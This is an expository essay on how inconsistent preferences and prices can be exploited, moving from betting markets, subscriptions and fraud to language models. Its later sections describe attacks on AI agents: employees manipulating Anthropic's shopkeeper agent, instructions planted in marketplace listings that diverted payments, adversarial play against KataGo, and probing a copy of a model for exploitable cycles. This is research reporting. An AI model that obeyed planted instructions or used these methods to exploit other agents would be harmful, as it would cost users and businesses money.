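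Prices were inconsistent more often between bets on related questions. For example, a trader could sometimes spend less than $1 in total on two bets, one on the favourite to win and one on the underdog to win or lose by only one point. At least one was sure to pay $1, because the second bet loses only if the favourite wins by two or more, and then the first bet pays. Cheng and colleagues found 290 such opportunities, with a median return of about 1%. But in three-quarters of them, the trader could buy only about 15 pairs on average before running out of sellers, which at a 1% return is a profit of around 15 cents.

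Inconsistencies last longer if nobody can collect the profit from them quickly. Suppose a trader holds NO tokens on two of three candidates. At least one of the tokens must pay $1, and both will if the third candidate wins, so together they are worth exactly $1 plus a YES token on the third candidate. Polymarket's conversion tool lets him exchange them for the dollar and the YES token immediately, so he can take his profit and use the money again. The tool does not work in the other direction, so a trader who buys a full set of underpriced YES tokens has to wait for the result, which may be months away.

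In April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 periods when prices were inconsistent in the direction the tool does not support, and only 36 in the direction it does. More than half of all these periods lasted at least 50 minutes. Both kinds of inconsistency are equally visible and equally certain to pay, so the most natural explanation for the difference is that the quick profits attract more exploiters.

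Profits from the tool have also fallen. The typical conversion made about $1 in the first half of 2024, $0.20 in late 2024 and 2025, and $0.08 by early 2026. Gebele and colleagues caution that the fall may partly reflect changes in which events people bet on. They put the total profit in their sample at $1.12 million and found that a small group of accounts dominated the profits from conversions.

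Price gaps between platforms are harder to close. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, found lasting price differences between platforms on questions that meant the same thing. A trader cannot cancel a YES token on one platform against a NO token on another. He also has to check that both platforms will settle the question the same way, because a small difference in wording could make him lose both bets.

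### Betting on generous odds

Prices can be wrong without being inconsistent. If a favourite's token costs $0.90 and the underdog's costs $0.10, the prices add up to $1 and there is no Dutch book. But if the underdog's true chance is only 5%, buyers of its token lose half their money on average. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports such losses among buyers of unlikely outcomes on Polymarket, including in markets without fees and among experienced accounts. Whoever takes the other side can expect to gain on average, but could lose any particular bet.

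The same applies to using one platform's prices to bet against another's. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), a trader who believed Polymarket's prices and bet against Kalshi's would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contests but lost money on the races for governor.

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, tried a strategy of this kind with real money. They used the bookmakers' own odds, averaged across up to 32 bookmakers, to estimate the true chance of each football result, and bet whenever one bookmaker offered much more than that chance justified. For example, an average payout of $2 per dollar staked implies a 50% chance. They subtracted five percentage points to allow for the bookmakers' commission and leave a safety margin, then bet only if some bookmaker would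 pay more than $2.22 (1 ÷ 0.45).

| Test | Number of bets | Share won | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with final odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 44.4% | 3.5% |
| Simulation with odds 1 to 5 hours before the game, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | 47.6% | 9.9% |
| Practice bets without money, 2016 | 407 | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| Real bets, 2016 | 265 | 47.2% | 8.5% |

The real bets made a profit of $957.50. More of them lost than won, so this was not arbitrage. Luck could have played a part, since random betting would have done as well as the practice and real bets combined about one time in 11. The simulations are much stronger evidence that the strategy works, because random betting would almost never match their returns.

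Kaunitz and colleagues gave up after bookmakers began restricting their accounts, a few months into the real betting. Their standard stake was $50, but one bookmaker would accept no more than $1.25 and another no more than $11.11. Some insisted on inspecting bets by hand before accepting them.

A bookmaker can therefore offer exploitable odds for years without losing much to the people who know how to exploit them, by recognising winning customers and turning them away. It doesn't need to find and correct every generous price, which would take work and might drive away ordinary customers. Loomes and colleagues recommended the same defence to householders, who can ignore sellers at the door without examining their own preferences. A trader with a standing order on Polymarket can't choose who accepts it, and can only cancel it before someone does.

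The restrictions also change who takes advantage of whom, because a bookmaker that removes winning customers is left mostly with losing ones. Kaunitz and colleagues consider removing winners discriminatory and want governments to forbid it or make bookmakers admit that they do it.

### Contracts that people overpay for

A company can profit from its customers' mistakes without trading with them repeatedly or finding any inconsistency in its own market. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month, so they paid over $17 per visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 per visit. On average, they gave up about $600 in savings over their membership.

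The clubs didn't hide the cheaper option, but members seem to have overestimated how often they would go or how promptly they would cancel. Monthly memberships renewed automatically, and on average more than two months passed between a member's last visit and cancellation. People who paid extra to be able to leave at any time were also 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who signed up for a full year.

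Some members may have chosen the flat fee deliberately. It makes the next visit free, so a person who has trouble getting to the gym might be willing to pay for it as an incentive to go. This would justify part of the $600, but it wouldn't explain why people kept paying after they had stopped going.

The pattern fits the naive borrowers in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, who also overestimate their future self-control. As in that model, the seller doesn't need to know which customers are making the mistake. A club can set its fees based on how often its members come on average.

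Sellers can profit equally from customers who forget. *Selling Subscriptions*, a 2023 working paper by Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, studied what happens when banks replace payment cards, as they regularly do. A subscription can then lapse unless the customer supplies the new card details, so the customer has to decide whether to keep it. Cancellations rose sharply at these times. The economists estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenues by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. Someone who forgets about a subscription need not have inconsistent preferences, and would probably cancel it if reminded.

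Hidden fees also raise spending outside economic models. In an experiment, the ticket website StubHub showed some users the full price from the start and others the fees only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary, Sweeney and Tadelis) reports that users who saw the fees late spent about 21% more. Formal immunity wouldn't have helped these users anticipate the fees, though experience with similar websites might have.

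In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, competition returns such fees to customers. If credit card companies behaved the same way, limiting their fees would lead them to charge more for something else. Sumit Agarwal, Souphala Chomsisengphet, Neale Mahoney and Johannes Stroebel studied a 2009 American law that limited certain credit card fees. They estimated that it saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year and found no sign that lenders had raised interest charges to make up for it, so the lenders had apparently been keeping much of the money.

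### Fraud

A fraudster makes money by getting the victim to believe something false. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses for 2024. Investment scams accounted for $5.7 billion, and scams in which the criminal impersonated someone, such as a bank or government official, for nearly $3 billion. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses that year, including $6.6 billion from investment fraud and $2.8 billion from business e-mail compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a supplier or manager and asks an employee to make a payment.

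Some victims report to both agencies, so adding these totals would count some losses twice. The FBI's figure also includes losses by businesses.

None of these methods requires an inconsistent victim. An employee who pays a forged invoice is doing what she should do with a genuine one, and an investor who trusts a fake trading website may be reasoning correctly from false evidence. A fraudster might also use a victim's inconsistencies, such as by breaking a large payment into small ones. The official categories describe the story the criminal told, not the victim's preferences, so they can't show how often fraudsters do this.

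The few dollars a month in the grocery study can't be compared directly with the billions lost to fraud, because the grocery figure is for one household and the fraud figures are for a whole country. If each of about 130 million American households could be pumped for $26 a year, half the two-year figure calculated earlier, the total would be around $3.4 billion in early-1990s prices, or about $7 billion today. That is not trivial next to the $12.5 billion lost to fraud, but the calculation is very crude and relies on violations that may be errors in the price data. More importantly, nobody took any money from the households in the grocery study, while criminals really took the $12.5 billion.

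The Polymarket estimates do count money that traders made from inconsistent prices, but even the higher one, $39.6 million in a year, is about 0.3% of the fraud losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission. That comparison is also imperfect, because far more people can be defrauded than bet on Polymarket, and the people who lost to arbitrageurs had chosen to gamble.

Inconsistency is also much easier to measure than deception. Economists can calculate a money pump index from receipts, and find arbitrage in public trading records, without asking anybody whether they lost money. A fraud enters the statistics only if the victim notices and reports it, and many victims do neither. To try to correct for this, the Federal Trade Commission estimated that true losses in 2023 were between $24 billion and $158 billion, depending on how many large losses go unreported, compared with about $10 billion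 reported.

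## AI systems: measured inconsistency and observed exploitation

Researchers can test an AI system for inconsistency much more thoroughly than they can test a household. Supermarket records show only what a household bought, but researchers can ask a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) thousands of questions about its preferences and the probabilities it assigns to various events. Companies have also begun to let language models buy, sell and negotiate, so there is some evidence about how other parties exploit them.

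### Cycles in language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first. They then sampled groups of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices formed a cycle. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of these groups. The models' rate fell sharply as they became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest.

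Omohundro's argument would predict this trend, but a 1% rate still leaves many cycles. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million groups of three, so about 207,000 of them would be cycles. Many of these could be random variation that would disappear if someone asked again, but an exploiter needs only one that persists and involves goods he can supply.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that a single scale of utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. A replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted such scales to seven newer models, and the scales correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. How much these preferences guide behaviour is less clear. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option only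 a little over 60% of the time. The replication's title refers to a similar gap between the models' utilities and behaviour.

Another objection is that the models had to pick one of the two options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the situation. When asked about their stated preferences, they gave such answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice can therefore make a model's preferences look complete when they are not. Incomplete preferences don't make a model easy to exploit, since an agent that has them can avoid losses by refusing anything worse than an option it has turned down.

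Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that a single ranking lies behind a language model's choices. They tested seven open-weight models on four lists of 50 items, repeating each comparison with different wordings and with the items in both orders. Suppose a model picks A over B, and B over C, at least half the time each. If it has one ranking and equal random noise on every item, it should pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

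Some violations were cycles. In one set of dilemmas, a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Cycles count clearly against a single ranking, but the milder violations are weaker evidence. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, it breaks the rule without having a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model allows more noise for some outcomes than for others, which can produce such violations even when there is a single ranking.

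Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings, perhaps because it learned from millions of people with different values, and that each answer follows one of them. Such a model would resemble Bales's company board, whose directors are all consistent but whose votes form a cycle. For some models, one ranking was enough for most tasks. Gemma 4 31B, for example, needed one for the car dilemmas and both factual tasks but about three for judging jokes.

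Some software agents ask a language model how much their user would pay for various items, then act on the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise these judgments. Such inconsistency could cost the user money. Suppose an agent values item A at $50 and item B at $40, but would pay $15 to exchange B for A. A trader could sell the agent B for $40, charge $15 to exchange it for A, and buy A back for $50, leaving the agent with a $5 loss. This hypothetical example assumes that the agent would sell an item for the same amount it would pay.

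*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices could also depend on economically irrelevant features of the menu. Whoever writes the menu may then be able to steer a model's choice, as Ramsey warned about inconsistent people.

### Pricing an incoherent forecast

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how incoherent forecasts were by the profit a trader could make from them. They treated each forecast as the opening price of an automated market maker, a program that accepts every trade and changes its price in response. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to q receives ln q − ln p dollars if the event happens, and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) dollars if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative.

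Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. The trader lowers these prices to about 45% and 55%, so that they add up to 100%.

| | The event happens | It does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the first price | −11 cents | +10 cents |
| Moving the second price | +12 cents | −9 cents |
| Trader's profit | +1 cent | +1 cent |

Paleka and colleagues counted a set of forecasts as a failure if a trader could be guaranteed a profit of at least one cent from it. OpenAI's o1-mini, which they considered one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on 58% of pairs of opposite questions taken from forecasting websites and on 56% of pairs that asked the same question in different words. Across all ten kinds of test, the guaranteed profit averaged about six cents per set of questions. Nobody placed the trades, but the total for 5,000 sets would be around $300.

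Newer models do much better on some tests. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether a model's direct answer agrees with its answers to the smaller questions on which it depends. Suppose a model is given a news source's record and assigns a 70% probability to the source being careful. It also assigns a report a 90% probability of being true if the source is careful and a 40% probability if it is not. When asked directly, it should then give the report a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 probability of being true.

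Potash asked seven models these questions in separate conversations. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. By Paleka and colleagues' measure, the profit grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a 1.5-point error on a pair of opposite questions near 50% would earn a trader about two hundredths of a cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were significantly less consistent. Longer reasoning didn't help, since some of the less consistent models wrote about ten times as much reasoning as the two best.

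Potash also distinguished lasting inconsistency from answers that changed with the wording of the question. In Claude Opus 5.5, he detected only the effects of wording. Averaging several answers would reduce these effects, but a trader could still profit from an agent that didn't average, by asking it the same question in several ways, buying at its lowest price and selling at its highest.

Forecasts about real events may be harder to keep consistent than answers about records supplied with the prompt. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*) studied a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web searches. It could, for instance, give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. They trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a set of related questions and revise the forecasts together. The table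 compares this method with other ways of revising forecasts. Forecast error is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened.

| Method | Forecast error | Inconsistency among options that should add up to 100% | Inconsistency among nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
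| Adjusting the numbers until they are consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Two of these methods removed all the inconsistency that Yuan and colleagues measured, but one improved the forecasts only slightly and the other made them worse. A bettor with better information would therefore have made more money on average betting against the untrained model's revised forecasts than against the originals, even though these tests no longer revealed any Dutch book.

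*Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the extreme example of a system that assigns each of three options a probability of one-third, whatever the question. This system passes every coherence test in the study but provides no information. If one option has a 60% chance of being correct, a bettor who knows this can pay the system 33 cents for a bet that pays $1 if that option is correct, and gain 27 cents on average.

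More consistent models tend to forecast more accurately. Paleka and colleagues found a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy for tests involving conditional probabilities, but little or none for several other tests. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to pass one test, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other tests.

### No recorded money pump

There appears to be no published case of anyone running a money pump on a deployed AI system for real stakes. Paleka and colleagues mentioned exploiting a system with intransitive preferences only as future work.

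Most of the inconsistencies researchers have found in AI systems would be hard to exploit for money. Cyclic preferences about whom a car should hit, for example, don't involve anything the model could trade. A shopping agent handles money, but it usually buys what its user asked for and stops. To exploit it, someone would need a cycle in its preferences among goods it buys repeatedly, and would have to offer those goods in the right order before anyone checked the account.

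A language model starts each new conversation with no record of what it has already turned down, unless its operator provides one, so a trader might be able to spread a money pump over several conversations. Nobody seems to have tested this with real money.

### Customers and an AI shopkeeper

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), customers took real money from an AI system. Anthropic put a version of its AI model Claude, called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The programmer Simon Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Claudius's instructions to generate profits and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

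Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and some persuaded it to reduce prices it had already quoted. According to Anthropic, it also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that 99% of the customers worked for Anthropic, so a 25% staff discount applied to almost everybody. Claudius agreed, but it did not reliably learn from such mistakes, and the shop lost money.

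For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better records and research tools, and added a second AI agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it shared many of its weaknesses.

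Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic attributes much of this to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Better prompts also helped, as did employees getting tired of asking for discounts.

Some of them later tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which would have given them a profit from a single trade. Another persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that an employee had been elected to the job, and the project's staff had to intervene.

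An engineer also proposed a contract that fixed the price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound. If onions later cost more, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. At $0.80 a pound the shop would have owed $60, so someone who knew more about onion prices could have profited at the shop's expense. The two AI agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and they also found ways to get free goods.

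Customers used persuasion, false claims and offers that the agents had not thought through, none of which required the agents to have cyclic preferences. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius may have had consistent preferences that gave more weight to pleasing customers than to making a profit. In that case, the loss fell on the shop's owner, who wanted something different.

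The customers were colleagues playing a game, and Anthropic encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The project therefore shows which methods work on such an agent, but not how often ordinary customers would use them.

### Buying agents in a simulated market

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested AI agents as buyers, using simulated customers, businesses and money. In one market with 300 restaurants, 100 agents each had to find a restaurant with the right dishes and amenities at the lowest price. A suitable meal was worth twice its average price to the customer, and an unsuitable one was worth nothing. If a suitable meal cost $10 on average, a customer who got it for $9 gained $11, while one who paid $9 for the wrong meal lost $9.

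Some restaurants used invented awards and reviews or false warnings about competitors in their advertising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to the dishonest businesses. Instructions planted in a business's description often diverted all of these weaker models' payments.

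All the models also shared a weakness that a seller could use without lying. They accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was hard to deceive, always took the first offer in some tests. A business could profit by replying quickly and charging more, without knowing anything about an individual customer's preferences.

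When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses, and the loss did not require an exploiter to plan it. Newer models have replaced those tested, so the exact rates may be out of date.

Differences in negotiating ability can also cost an agent's user money. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got significantly better deals for their users than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. A user with the weaker agent may never learn that a better deal was possible, because a bad deal looks much like any other purchase.

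### Practising on a copy

Exploiters in these markets can succeed without studying a particular agent closely, whereas the people who attacked Go programs could study their target as much as they liked.

KataGo is a freely available program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it. Their program could play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and consult that copy to predict its replies. It learned to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It won by leading KataGo into serious mistakes, typically ones that lost a large ring-shaped group of stones.

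KataGo became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself, but neither those games nor its human opponents had exposed the weakness clearly enough for anyone to fix it. After the search found the weakness, people could exploit it too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. The method also worked against other leading Go programs.

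In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the attack: training on positions designed to show the weakness, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat it.

The Go attack required less access than the source code access Bales mentions. The attackers needed to query a copy of KataGo, but they did not need to understand how its neural network worked.

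Having a copy of an agent makes its preferences much easier to learn. A person who has just lost money may become suspicious, as Chu and Chu's subjects did after a round or two, and a bookmaker can close the account of someone who wins too often. A fixed copy doesn't learn from earlier attempts, and the person using it can restart it. Someone with a copy of a language model could ask it to compare all 124,750 pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, look for a cycle in its preferences, and approach the deployed system only after finding one. If many companies used the same model, the same cycle might work against all of them.

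Companies that sell access to a model without releasing it can watch for suspicious questions, limit how many each customer asks, and change the model. They can also search the model for cycles before anyone else does. But in Go, new attacks on KataGo still succeeded even though the defenders had the same access to it as the attackers.

KataGo lost because it misjudged certain positions. It consistently preferred winning to losing, so its defeats were not money pumps, and making its preferences more consistent would not have corrected its misjudgments. Go also has built-in conditions that an exploiter in a market would have to create. The opponent always wants to win, and a player can't leave the game without losing it. A trading agent that becomes suspicious can refuse the next offer and keep what it has.
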